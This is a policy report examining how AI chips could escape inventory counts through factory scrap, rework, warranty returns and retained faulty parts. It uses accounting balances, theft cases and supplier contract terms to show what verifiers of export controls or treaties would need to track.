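# Scrap, rework and warranty returns as diversion channels for AI chips

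## What does it mean for an AI chip to leave the count?

AI chips are processors built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies install them in data centers by the thousand, and a small number of firms make nearly all of the advanced ones. Many researchers and some governments see the chips as the most practical part of AI to control because they are expensive, specialized and hard to copy. The first step in controlling them is to keep a count, which is a record of how many exist, where they are and who holds them.

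Chips leave the count mostly for routine reasons. Some fail a test at the factory, some go back to the supplier under warranty, and the rest are retired with their servers as they age. Each of these events can produce a write-off, an entry that removes a unit from the count as scrapped, destroyed, lost or returned. If the entry is false, whoever has the chip can keep using it or sell it, and its location no longer appears in the records. Diversion means moving a chip to a user or place that the rules forbid or the records do not show.

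### Who wants the chips counted

Export-control enforcers want chips counted. The United States announced licensing requirements for advanced chips bound for China in August 2022 and has since widened them, so its officials need to know whether permitted buyers still have the chips they bought. In September 2026 three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called diversion "indisputable" and its volume unknown. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. The H200 chips that Nvidia may sell to certain Chinese customers must already pass through an inspection in the United States first, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would go further and require a mechanism for tracking chips abroad. Facility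 inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip would all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House committee's version lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the options, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip-export bills for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

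Other people want to count chips to verify a treaty that does not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and update a register of those chips at least every 90 days. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain why a treaty should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and new training methods let scattered sites train a model together, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry that would track chips from fabrication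 to destruction. The usual model is nuclear accounting, but chip accounting has to rely more on paperwork because chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out.

### From wafer to data center

The H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip in 2024, is a good example because the outline of its route is public. It begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 millimeters across. A factory prints many copies of one circuit onto the wafer in hundreds of steps. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process from there. The holder at this stage is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs; Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The foundry can count its wafers and knows how many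 copies of the circuit each one carries, but it does not yet know how many of them work.

Finished wafers typically go to a different plant, where machines cut them into individual pieces of silicon, called dies, and test each one. The yield is the share of dies without defects. An outsider who knows that a foundry shipped 1,000 wafers also needs the yield to work out how many good dies exist, and that figure comes from the companies that make and test the dies.

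Good dies then go into packages. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The memory beside an AI processor comes in HBM stacks, each made of several memory dies bonded on top of one another. A TSMC process called CoWoS joins the stacks and the processor die on one base. The resulting package is what most people mean by an AI chip. Six stacks surround the H100's processor, but two versions of the product ship with only five enabled and a third ships with all six. Anyone estimating the number of packages from the memory supply therefore needs to know the mix of versions.

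The packaging plant tests the packages again and runs them at extreme temperatures and voltages to expose weak ones. Contract manufacturers then mount the packages that pass on circuit boards to make modules. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. The modules plug into servers, where technicians can replace them individually; one common H100 server holds eight. The servers go into racks in a data center, whose owner, often a cloud company, is the last to hold the chips and usually holds them longest. But the owner may well record servers, while the packaging plant recorded packages, and converting one record into the other requires knowing what is inside each server.

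Most of this happens in Asia, though Nvidia has begun to make chips in Arizona and assemble systems in Texas. At each handover, whoever is counting the chips has to reconcile the new company's records with the previous company's.

### The balance a counter tries to close

Once packages exist, a counter can try to close a simple balance:

units made = units in service + units in stock or transit + documented exits + units unexplained

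Nuclear inspectors work with the same balance. At a reactor they mostly count whole items, such as fuel rods and assemblies, and back up the count with cameras and seals, as *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) describes. The formula for the unexplained part, which the trade calls material unaccounted for or MUF, appears in the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*:

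MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the inventory at the start of the period, X the sum of additions, Y the sum of removals, and PE the inventory physically present at the end. The remainder is PB + X − Y − PE. Some remainder is normal in a plant that handles material in bulk, because measurements are uncertain. Packaged AI chips are countable items, so their remainder should be zero, and any other figure is a reason to investigate.

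In a hypothetical case, a company makes 10,000 packages in its first year, and someone moves 50 of them to an undeclared site. The table shows the company's books before and after that person files a false write-off.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In service | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| In stock or transit | 700 | 700 |
| Documented exits | 250 | 300 |
| Unexplained | 50 | 0 |

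In the first column, MUF is (0 + 10,000 − 250) − 9,700 = 50, which prompts an inspector to ask questions. A false entry then lists 50 packages as failed and crushed. This raises Y to 300 and reduces MUF to zero, so the books balance even though the 50 packages are still running at the undeclared site.

A counter who looks only at the unexplained line will miss the false entry. A safer figure is the unexplained units plus every write-off that nobody independent has confirmed. With no confirmations, that sum is 300 in both columns, because the false entry only moves 50 units from the unexplained line to the write-offs. If inspectors had watched the destruction of 200 units, 100 would remain in doubt in both columns. Only evidence about how chips left the count can reduce that number, so counting the chips in service and in stock more carefully will not lower it.

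Location checks of the kind in the Chip Security Act would not obviously help either. They test whether a chip is where the records place it, and the records place a destroyed chip nowhere. An auditor at the data center has no slot to look in, and silence is just what one would expect from a chip that has gone through a crusher. (If such a chip did answer, that would be strong evidence of fraud.)

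Scher and colleagues address this problem in their draft treaty by counting broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the treaty's technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. The 50 packages in the example would then stay in the "stock" line, and the holder would have to present them.

Where the count starts also matters. If "units made" means packages that pass the final test, a die or HBM stack that drops out earlier is never counted, so it can disappear without a false write-off. The draft treaty would begin monitoring at the fabrication of processor dies and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Even then, dies would be hard to account for, because although they can be counted like fuel rods, the number of good ones is a test result that varies with the yield. An outsider's estimate will therefore probably show some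 discrepancy even when everyone is honest.

### Five ways out

A chip or its main parts can leave the count through five exits:

1. Failed dies do not pass the test that follows cutting. The foundry or the test plant holds them.
2. Rejected HBM stacks fail at the memory maker or at the packaging plant.
3. Reworked modules have failed a test, and a technician repairs or reassembles them so that they can go through it again. The module may rejoin the count, while the parts that came off it may not.
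4. Warranty returns go back to the supplier under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), which is permission to send in a faulty unit for repair, replacement or credit. In an advance replacement the supplier ships the new unit before the faulty one comes back.
5. Retired servers go to firms in the IT asset disposition (ITAD) trade, which remove, wipe, resell or recycle old equipment, chips included.

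Whether a chip's exit from the count is dangerous depends on three separate questions. There is little public evidence on any of them for AI chips, so the discussion below is mostly expectation based on how the scrap, rework and warranty trades work.

The first question is whether the unit still works. Scrap may still work, because it is anything its holder has decided not to use or sell as good product. A failed die or memory stack may be dead or may only fall short of a specification. A part removed from a module during rework may be the faulty one or a healthy neighbor. A returned module may have a real fault or a misdiagnosed one. Retired servers are the most likely to work, since owners often replace them only because something faster has come out. How much an old chip is worth to a diverter is less clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that advanced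 chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months. Nvidia, which has an interest in the matter, tells shareholders that its software updates keep older products valuable. Both could be right, because a frontier laboratory has little use for old chips, but a buyer who can't get new ones because of export controls may pay well for them.

A working unit that leaves the count does no harm if someone reliable checks what happens to it. But often the only party that saw the event is the one that records it. The plant that rejects a die or a stack also logs the rejection, the workshop that reworks a module keeps its own list of discarded parts, and a contractor hired to destroy a server normally signs the certificate of destruction itself. Checks on warranty returns look more reliable, because a supplier that gives away a replacement has its own reason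 to examine what comes back.

Who gains from a false record depends on the channel. In a false warranty return, the customer ends up with two chips at the supplier's expense, so the supplier has reason to investigate. With a retired server, the contractor keeps the resale price, and the owner, who has already given up the machine, loses little by not asking. With dies, stacks and parts left over from rework, whoever can make the rejects saleable gains, possibly the manufacturer itself. A treaty could add another motive. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows for replacing aging chips. Under such a cap, a false write-off would hide one chip and help to justify making another.

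### Thieves, contractors and states

An employee who steals chips probably takes few of them. The motive is money, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The thief may control a scrap bin or one database entry but seldom the company's other records, and the employer wants to find out what happened.

Fraud by a contractor can grow larger because a recycler or repair shop takes custody of the units lawfully, and the owner does not expect to see all of them again. The contractor can certify that it has destroyed the listed items and sell them instead. The owner is a victim here too, though it may not be very interested in checking. It could still expose the fraud with a surprise visit or a check of serial numbers.

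A company or state that conceals its own chips is much harder to catch, because it both holds the chips and writes the records. Its failure reports, shipping papers and certificates can be consistent with one another and still be false. Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced states the main threat to a treaty of this kind. The number of chips diverted need not be large. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could find a data center with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A few hundred chips written off in a year would fall in the range where searching for data centers helps least. An internal audit can catch a thief and sometimes a contractor, but it is no use here because the auditor answers to whoever is hiding the chips. The draft treaty therefore forbids members to destroy even their own AI chips without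 outside oversight.

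## Which parts rejected in manufacture could still be used?

AI chips are tested on the wafer, in the memory stack, after packaging and on the finished module. A reject's usefulness depends mostly on which test it failed. Almost no one can use a faulty bare die, but a module rejected for a bad connector still holds a working AI chip.

### Wafer test

Plants usually run the first test while the dies are still joined in the wafer, although IAPS places it after the cut. A machine called a wafer prober touches each die, applies test patterns and measures the response. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), a survey of the data that chip factories collect, a die has to perform its functions and stay within limits on properties such as the time a signal takes to rise or fall. The plant uses both requirements to decide whether to package the die.

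A rejected die may therefore not work at all, or it may run too slowly, draw too much current or have a fault in one region. Designers of large processors plan for regional faults by including more copies of the basic computing block than the product will use. Nvidia's A100 die, the predecessor of the H100's, has 128 such blocks, and the standard product ships with 108 enabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market*. In principle, a die with 20 faulty blocks can still be sold as a standard A100.

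A simple model of yield shows why the spare blocks matter. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies with no defect at all is

share of perfect dies = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters. Suppose there is one defect per 1,000 square millimeters, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. The share of perfect dies is then e^(−0.826), or about 44%. A company that sold only perfect dies would scrap more than half of its output, and a company with 20 spare blocks can sell most of it. Big dies suffer most from defects. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, give the size of Huawei's Ascend processor as one reason for the poor yields at SMIC, China's largest foundry.

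The same design choice means that some rejects are nearly as good as the product. A die with 25 dead blocks fails as an A100, but its 103 working blocks are 95% of the number an A100 buyer gets. The maker can sell it as a lower-grade product if it has one that fits, and otherwise scraps it. Some processors are assembled from several smaller dies, called chiplets. *DT-MATCH* (2026) explains that a chiplet may have several connections to its neighbors, each with its own defects and spare capacity, so whether it is usable depends on which other chiplets the plant pairs it with.

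The test record at this stage can be very good. The prober produces a result for every position on the wafer, and many dies also have an electronic chip identifier (ECID), a number written permanently into the silicon that often gives the wafer and position. An inspector with a loose die could use its ECID to look up the test result, though this works less well for dead dies, whose ECID may be unreadable. The test record also doesn't show what happened to a die after it was rejected. If that was recorded at all, it is in the plant's scrap log.

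### HBM stack test

Memory makers also reject parts. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes sample HBM-type stacks that researchers built and X-rayed for typical faults. They thinned the silicon to 50 micrometers, thinner than most paper, and joined the layers with solder-capped copper pillars 20 micrometers wide. The faults were unbonded solder, voids in the joints and pillars that missed their pads. Current stacks have 8 to 12 memory dies with thousands of vertical connections, according to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an industry primer based partly on private interviews, and a single bad connection can disable the whole device.

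Taller stacks fail more often. If each added die bonds correctly 99 times in 100 (again an invented figure), about 8% of eight-die stacks and 11% of twelve-die stacks fail. Most of the memory in a failed stack is good, but nobody is likely to pull apart bonded layers of such thin silicon to recover it. But if a stack stores data correctly and only misses its speed target, the maker could sell it for a slower product, and a diverter could use it the same way.

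To limit such losses, makers test dies before stacking and use only those that pass, called known good dies. It is unclear how long this will remain normal. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) describes it as the conventional approach but rules it out for future chips built by bonding whole wafers, which include faulty dies along with working ones. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) considers selecting dies already too expensive for high-volume products, and recommends stacking finished wafers and collecting detailed failure data on each die instead. If the industry moves to bonding whole wafers, more working dies will be scrapped because they are bonded to faulty ones, though the records of them should improve.

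For now the memory maker probably holds the only record of its rejected stacks, since the packaging plant receives just the ones that passed.

### Test after packaging

Packaging combines parts that have already passed testing, so its scrap consists largely of good components. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, includes an example with 16 small dies placed side by side on a shared base, a common arrangement. The plant tests the dies before assembly and again once all of them are on the base. When the first test caught only half of the faults, so many assemblies failed that the scrap made this the most expensive option, even though the testing was cheap. Catching 95% of faults gave the lowest total cost. These results are calculations, not factory data, but they explain why a plant will pay a great deal to keep bad dies out of expensive packages.

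Some packages fail anyway because a joint is bad or a part was damaged during assembly. Suppose a package has one processor and six HBM stacks, and each of the seven attachments succeeds 99% of the time. The whole package then works about 93% of the time (0.99^7). Out of 1,000 packages begun, 68 fail, and those 68 contain about 58 good processors and nearly 350 good stacks. IAPS estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. At this invented loss rate, making 1.5 million good packages would also produce about 109,000 rejects. The real number could be several times higher or lower. Still, it is hard to find a plausible loss rate that would keep a major product's rejects in the hundreds, the range where a hidden data center becomes difficult to find.

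Other packages fail only under some operating conditions. *CMOS 2.0* notes that testers must reach hundreds of billions of transistors through a few thousand pins at most, and that minor defects may cause failures only at certain voltages or temperatures. Makers therefore increasingly rely on system-level tests, which run the chip roughly as a customer would. A package that fails under extreme heat in the final stress test might run for a long time in a cool room at reduced speed. No maker could sell it with a warranty, but a buyer who can't get anything else might accept the risk.

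Replacing a bad HBM stack with a good one is very hard in practice. Each stack sits on thousands of solder joints only 20 to 30 micrometers apart, and it shares a base with the neighboring stacks and the processor. Lifting any part off stresses the thin silicon and the joints around it. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that nobody can take such an assembly apart in the field and that the whole package is typically scrapped when one stack fails.

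Selling the package with the bad stack switched off is easier. Two of the H100's three versions need only five working stacks. If Nvidia sorts packages this way, one with a single bad stack becomes an ordinary H100 and never enters the scrap stream. A package with two bad stacks would match no version, so the plant would write it off even though it contained a good processor and four good stacks.

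Records should be easier to keep for packages than for bare dies, because there are far fewer packages, they are large enough to mark on the outside, and the ECID can be read from a processor that still responds.

### Module test

The contract manufacturer tests each finished module again. A failure at this point may come from the package or from a power component, connector or joint on the board. Technicians can fix only the board faults, by replacing the component and repeating the test, much as repair shops do with used modules.

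The best available hint of how often a rejected module contains a usable AI chip comes from customer returns. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* quotes an interviewee as saying that Nvidia can recover about 60 of every 100 returned units and that the other 40 have damage in the silicon itself. If this is even roughly right, most failed modules contain a sound AI chip. But the figure comes from one person, and factory rejects may differ because they have not aged in use.

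Rework can also make the records ambiguous. A technician who gives up on a board may save the package on it, and the plant then writes off the module's serial number while the chip stays in use under another. This is legitimate, but in the plant's records it looks the same as the destruction of a chip unless the plant logs package and board numbers separately.

### Ranking the rejects

The table ranks the main kinds of rejected part from most to least usable. The ranking is an inference from how the parts are made, and tests on real scrap might change it.

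| Reject | What still works | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| Module with a board fault | The whole AI chip | A repaired or new board |
| Good processor in a package with one bad HBM stack | The processor and most of the memory | A way to run it with less memory, which the maker's software may block |
| Die with some faulty cores | Most of the processor | HBM, a packaging line, a board and software |
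| Good HBM stack on a failed package | The stack, if it survives removal | Removal without damage, then a packaging line and a processor |
| Die dead on power-up | Nothing | No realistic use |

The second and third rows differ greatly in who could use the parts. A thief or dishonest recycler could sell a module or a nearly good package to someone who plugs it in. Loose dies and stacks are valuable only to an organization that can package them, in practice a chip company or a state backing one.

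Huawei is one such organization. In violation of export controls, it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, and Patel and colleagues credit this "die bank" with sustaining its AI chip production through 2024 and 2025. The case shows that millions of unpackaged dies can reach a sanctioned company. It does not show that anyone could do the same with rejected Nvidia silicon, because Huawei's dies were good and of its own design, while a buyer of Nvidia's rejects would also need boards and software.

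Scarcity could also change the order of the lower rows. In September 2025 the same analysts expected memory rather than processors to limit Huawei. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. A company short of memory may want a salvaged stack more than a die with faulty cores, because it can use the stack with a processor of its own design.

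### Engineering samples and the "7936SP"

Some working chips are never counted as sales. Chip companies make engineering samples, which are early units used to check a design and develop its software, and a few of these have ended up with private owners.

The best-known AI example is a version of the A100 with better specifications than the standard one. Chinese sellers offered it on eBay as the 7936SP, named after its number of cores. Tom's Hardware found that it has 124 of its 128 blocks enabled, 16 more than the standard A100, which gives it about 15% more cores. One variant also has all six memory stacks enabled, giving it 96 gigabytes instead of the usual maximum of 80, and sold for $18,000 to $19,800. It came with no warranty and no official driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip.

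The origin of these units is unclear. Tom's Hardware considered two explanations, that samples had leaked out of Nvidia's laboratory or that Nvidia had built a custom model for one client. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA A100 “Ampere” GPUs With 7936 Cores Being Sold In China*, leaned toward a third, that Nvidia had been shipping them to China itself. Both reports rely on sale listings and screenshots, and neither estimates how many units exist. If the units were samples, a count that starts with finished products would have missed them.

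HotHardware's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Data Center GPU With Monstrous 120GB HBM3 Spotted* reports that before the first H100s reached the market, a blogger posted a screenshot of a computer that appeared to contain one with 120 gigabytes of memory, supposedly from a "mysterious friend". A screenshot is easy to fake, so this is weaker evidence, and at most a hint that samples leak early.

Samples are also less useful than their specifications suggest. ChintzyPC's *RTX 3080 Ti 20GB engineering sample PCB analysis and bench results* describes an unreleased Nvidia gaming card that the writer owns. It plays games about as well as a similar retail card, but it needs a modified driver and crashes on computing work, which is what an AI developer would need it for. One hobbyist's card is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the missing driver support for the 7936SP. A laboratory that wants to train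 a large model needs hundreds of identical, stable units, and assorted prototypes would be a poor source of them.

### HBM shipped inside simple packages

HBM stacks have reportedly reached China in quantity, though as new parts and not as rejects. American rules barred sales of HBM on its own to China but allowed chips containing HBM if their computing power stayed below a limit. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in April 2025, describes a trade that exploited this gap. It says the distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied Samsung HBM to the design company Faraday, which had another company, SPIL, package it beside a cheap logic die. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory.

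The published evidence for this is circumstantial. SemiAnalysis pointed to a surge in CoAsia's revenue right after the controls took effect. In September Patel and colleagues wrote that the company's revenue had returned to normal and that they believed the trade had stopped, partly because they had exposed it. They did not rule out other sources.

Their figures also suggest an upper limit on its size. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks and that Samsung had delivered 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the date they took full effect. That leaves about 1.6 million stacks from all other suppliers and methods combined. Their numbers imply roughly eight stacks per Huawei 910C, so the remaining stacks would equip about 200,000 of those chips. The packages from Faraday can account for only part of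 that total.

Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of HBM. Someone may have removed these HBM stacks from other packages, but they could equally be stacks that Huawei bought before the controls.

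The episode undermines any count that tracks HBM only through the product that contains it. On paper these stacks had become part of a weak, permitted chip, so someone counting them would have had no reason to follow them further. The episode does not show that failed AI chips are now a source of memory. SemiAnalysis thinks the companies designed these packages to come apart easily, which is not true of packages made with TSMC's CoWoS process.

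### Thefts from factories and their recyclers

Court cases and press reports about stolen factory scrap are few, at least among those that are easy to find in English and Chinese, and none of them clearly concerns rejected AI chips. Several involve good stock or equipment:

- In Taiwan a man received eight months in prison for embezzling 20 Nvidia V100s, an older AI chip, through his job. The court's reasons in the New Taipei District Court's *113年度審易字第4123號* refer to the indictment for the facts and do not indicate whether the chips were new, returned or scrap. He had not repaid anything by the time of sentencing.
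- In Malaysia prosecutors charged a former store worker at the contract manufacturer Jabil with stealing five boxes of Xilinx chips worth over RM1.15 million (about $270,000) from a locked and fenced store. He pleaded not guilty, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-factory worker charged with stealing RM1.15mil worth of computer chips* (2025).
- An engineer at King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that tests chips for others, allegedly stole and resold more than 50 test boards and other pieces of equipment. The company has recovered over 80% of them, as Wang and Hsiao, in *King Yuan Electronics recovers most stolen semiconductor test equipment, strengthens controls*, report.

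These cases suggest that factory insiders can get valuable items out of the factory. Missing scrap may be harder to notice than missing good stock, because the company expects scrap to disappear from its shelves.

The largest scrap case, from 2005, involves Citiraya Industries of Singapore, which recycled used chips and other electronic scrap for semiconductor companies by crushing it to recover precious metals. In December 2024, after nearly two decades on the run, its former chief executive faced a charge of misappropriating 6,791 kilograms of scrap that five companies had entrusted to the firm in 2005. Singapore Law Watch's *Former CEO of Citiraya Industries slapped with a misappropriation charge* lists among them Texas Instruments, the packaging company ChipPac and Infineon, which allegedly lost 2,918 kilograms. Scrap of this kind can return to the market as counterfeit parts. According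 to The Register (2005), a Singapore court also jailed former employees of AMD, Seagate, STMicro and 3M in 2005 for taking bribes from Citiraya, including one who took $1 million in total. These convictions show that a chip company can't always rely on its own staff to check the recycler.

A recent Taiwanese case, the New Taipei District Court's *112年度訴字第2787號*, shows how a thief can hide missing stock. From September 2021 to August 2023, a factory manager sold his employers' circuit boards to scrap dealers, who wanted the gold on them. The two companies that owned the boards told the court that he hid the shortage by buying boards already stripped of their gold and putting them in the warehouse. In March 2026 the court ordered one dealer to pay the companies NT$2.23 million (about $70,000). The dealer had bought well below the market price, knew that another employee normally handled scrap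 sales, and had received a message from the manager asking that the boss not see. The court cleared the other buyers because they had no clear reason to doubt that a factory manager was allowed to sell the factory's waste.

In both scrap cases the parties measured the losses in kilograms. Weight is a useful measure for people who trade in gold and copper, but it doesn't show how many working parts went missing. In the Taiwanese warehouse even counting the boards might have revealed nothing, because the stripped ones were there to keep the count up. The companies say the scheme was discovered when the head of one of them noticed crates of boards that were wet, stung the skin and had lost their gold color.

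## How can a warranty return or repair hide a missing chip?

A false warranty claim costs the supplier money, so warranty returns appear better guarded than scrap. But the supplier loses no money when a customer keeps an extra chip and pays for it, so it has little financial reason to prevent this. In most of these returns, the customer has one more chip for a few days than its servers need. Some contracts let the customer keep the extra chip permanently.

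### One return, from fault to spare stock

Nvidia sells complete AI servers under the name DGX and publishes the terms on which it replaces their parts. Many of its chips, however, are in other companies' servers. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), its engineers help find the fault in these chips, but the customer must return the chip through the server's maker. Anyone counting returns would therefore need records from each server maker as well as from Nvidia.

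A return starts when the customer notices a fault, such as a crash or a run of memory errors. Large operators actively look for faults. Meta's routine tests cover its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and other tests run alongside normal work, according to Project TBD's *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026). This anonymous research brief is also the main public account of what happens to Nvidia's returns in practice. That account relies on an interview with one Nvidia support employee who had been in the job for eight weeks, so its details could easily be incomplete or wrong.

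The customer then opens a support case, which requires an entitlement. This is a record of the customer's right to service, and it identifies the account, the product and, where applicable, the serial number. Nvidia starts an RMA only after a support engineer has confirmed the entitlement and found through troubleshooting that the part needs replacing. The engineer may ask for diagnostic data from the machine or remote access to it. So in most cases, Nvidia probably approves the return before any of its staff have seen the chip.

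After approval, the replacement ships by the next business day, and customers who pay more can get one within about four hours. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) allow advance replacement, in which the replacement ships before the faulty unit comes back. The replacement may be refurbished. Nvidia sometimes sends a technician to make the swap, who can at least see that a module came out of the server, but it offers these visits at its own discretion and only in some places.

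The customer has ten days from the day the replacement arrives to hand the faulty unit to the carrier in the packaging Nvidia supplied. Nvidia can extend the deadline or waive the return in writing. Otherwise, a customer who misses the deadline has bought the replacement and is invoiced at the current list price.

The interviewee told Project TBD that a faulty part normally goes back through the company that assembled the server, where it can wait two to five days for a carrier. Nvidia was testing direct collection from one large customer. Contract manufacturers then diagnose the part in Asia or Mexico, following Nvidia's instructions. A repair line in Dallas was due to open in July 2026. Repair can begin at once if Nvidia has already linked the serial number to a known defect. Repaired units go into spare stock and then to the next customers who need replacements, while the rest are scrapped.

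When repaired units run short, Nvidia takes replacements from new production. Each new replacement adds to the total number of chips but may never be recorded as a sale. Anyone estimating that total from sales figures will miss it unless the supplier also discloses its warranty shipments.

### Two chips against one entitlement

In this example, a customer has reported one of the eight chips in a server as faulty. The table compares the number of chips on the site with the number an auditor would find by opening the server.

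| Situation | Chips on the site | Chips in the server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 8 |
| Replacement delivered, faulty chip not yet sent back | 9 | 8 |
| Faulty chip handed to the carrier | 8 | 8 |
| Customer misses the deadline and pays the invoice | 9 | 8 |
| Contract allows the customer to keep the faulty chip | 9 | 8 |

The server looks complete in every row. An auditor learns about the ninth chip only by asking what happened to the chip that was removed, or by searching the storeroom.

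The overlap in the second row lasts ten days on paper, but the interviewee described a much longer one. Sometimes Nvidia learns that a batch of modules is likely to fail and sends replacements early, but the team whose software runs on those modules refuses to shut the machines down until the modules fail. The replacements then sit idle for weeks or months while the old modules keep running. Nvidia's terms allow extensions, so this may not break any rules. But a list of overdue returns will then include many slow customers and possibly a few dishonest ones, and a counter can't tell them apart from the list alone.

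The same interviewee said that Nvidia handles returns with "email and spreadsheets". Nvidia kept support cases, material plans and spare-parts forecasts in three separate systems, and staff moved information between them by hand. The company was looking for better tools at the time, so this may have changed. If the description is still roughly right, a mismatch between two lists could easily be a clerical error, and anyone who made a false entry could claim it was one.

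Serial numbers also move or change in ordinary returns. Once a replacement module is installed, the server contains a serial number that was not on the original invoice. A repaired module may go to a different customer months later with its old number. A package that is moved to a new board during rework gets a new module number. So a serial number in an unexpected place is weak evidence of diversion until someone checks it against the repair records.

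The date on which a customer writes off a faulty chip also matters. If the customer does so on the day Nvidia approves the RMA, the chip leaves the count while it is still in the rack. Keeping it in the customer's total until the repair line reports receiving it avoids this gap, although the customer then carries the risk of losses in transit.

Nvidia's basic warranty on networking equipment already avoids the overlap. The customer sends in the faulty hardware, and Nvidia ships the replacement only after receiving it, according to NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines*. But according to the interviewee, transit to Asia or Mexico takes more than a week in each direction, and few operators would accept a gap of several weeks in a server with eight expensive chips. A treaty could require this sequence, but it would probably have to fund spare chips at every site, which would also need to be counted.

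Current supplier audits would not be enough to catch a missing chip. Nvidia's 2025 terms provide for a yearly inventory of the equipment that a support contract covers, and let the company inspect sites to check it. These checks are meant to find equipment for which the customer has not paid the support fee, and a customer found to have underpaid by more than 5% must also reimburse the cost of the audit. The auditor is therefore looking for machines that are on site but not on the list, and a listed chip that is missing from the site is more the customer's problem than Nvidia's.

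### Faulty chips that customers may keep

Some customers don't have to send a faulty part back. Suppliers sell this as a security service, because the part may still contain confidential data. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) offered the service to owners of the DGX-1, an early AI server. They could keep defective parts after an RMA, as well as the whole tray of old processors when they upgraded to the next generation, even though those processors had not necessarily failed.

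For the later A100 server, NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) extended the right to every component in the system. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* still lists the service for DGX servers and network switches, and the retailer CompSource's *Dgx H200 8x 141gb Ext* offers it for about $103,000 on a server with eight H200s, or nearly $13,000 per chip. At that price the buyers are probably organizations with real secrets to protect, but a state that wanted a lawful reason to keep "broken" chips could easily afford it.

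How much security the service adds for the chip itself is debatable. Unlike solid-state drives, HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and Nvidia sells an apparently cheaper version of the service that covers only the drives. Modules do hold small amounts of permanent memory for their control software, so customers have some reason to worry. Still, a rule that let customers keep their drives but made them return their AI chips would probably reduce confidentiality only slightly for most of them.

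Dell sells a similar service, with limits, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Under Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024), a customer whose GPU fails gets a replacement and keeps the old one. The contract covers one repair per server over its term, and the customer may keep at most 5% of the GPUs in its covered servers, or one GPU if that is more. A customer with 1,000 servers of eight GPUs each could therefore keep 400, which is in the range where a hidden data center becomes hard to find.

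Those 400 chips would have failed in some way, and Dell can ask for part numbers to confirm it. But *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* estimates that Nvidia can recover more than half of the units it gets back, so a customer who keeps its failed GPUs may have many that a good workshop could repair. Dell requires the customer to keep physical control of the parts but leaves their disposal or destruction entirely to the customer.

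Dell's contract lets it cancel the service if a customer requests replacements at a rate materially above the standard one, and Dell says it constantly monitors failure rates. This would help a verifier because a supplier with thousands of customers can compare their claims, while an auditor of a single customer can't. The comparison catches excessive claims, but it won't catch a customer whose false claims stay within the normal range. That range is wider when the true failure rate is less well known.

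Customers can also buy spare DGX parts in advance and manage the stock themselves. These spares work but are kept in a storeroom most of the time, so they belong in the "stock" line of the count. Each swap should lower that line by one until a new spare arrives.

### How often AI chips fail

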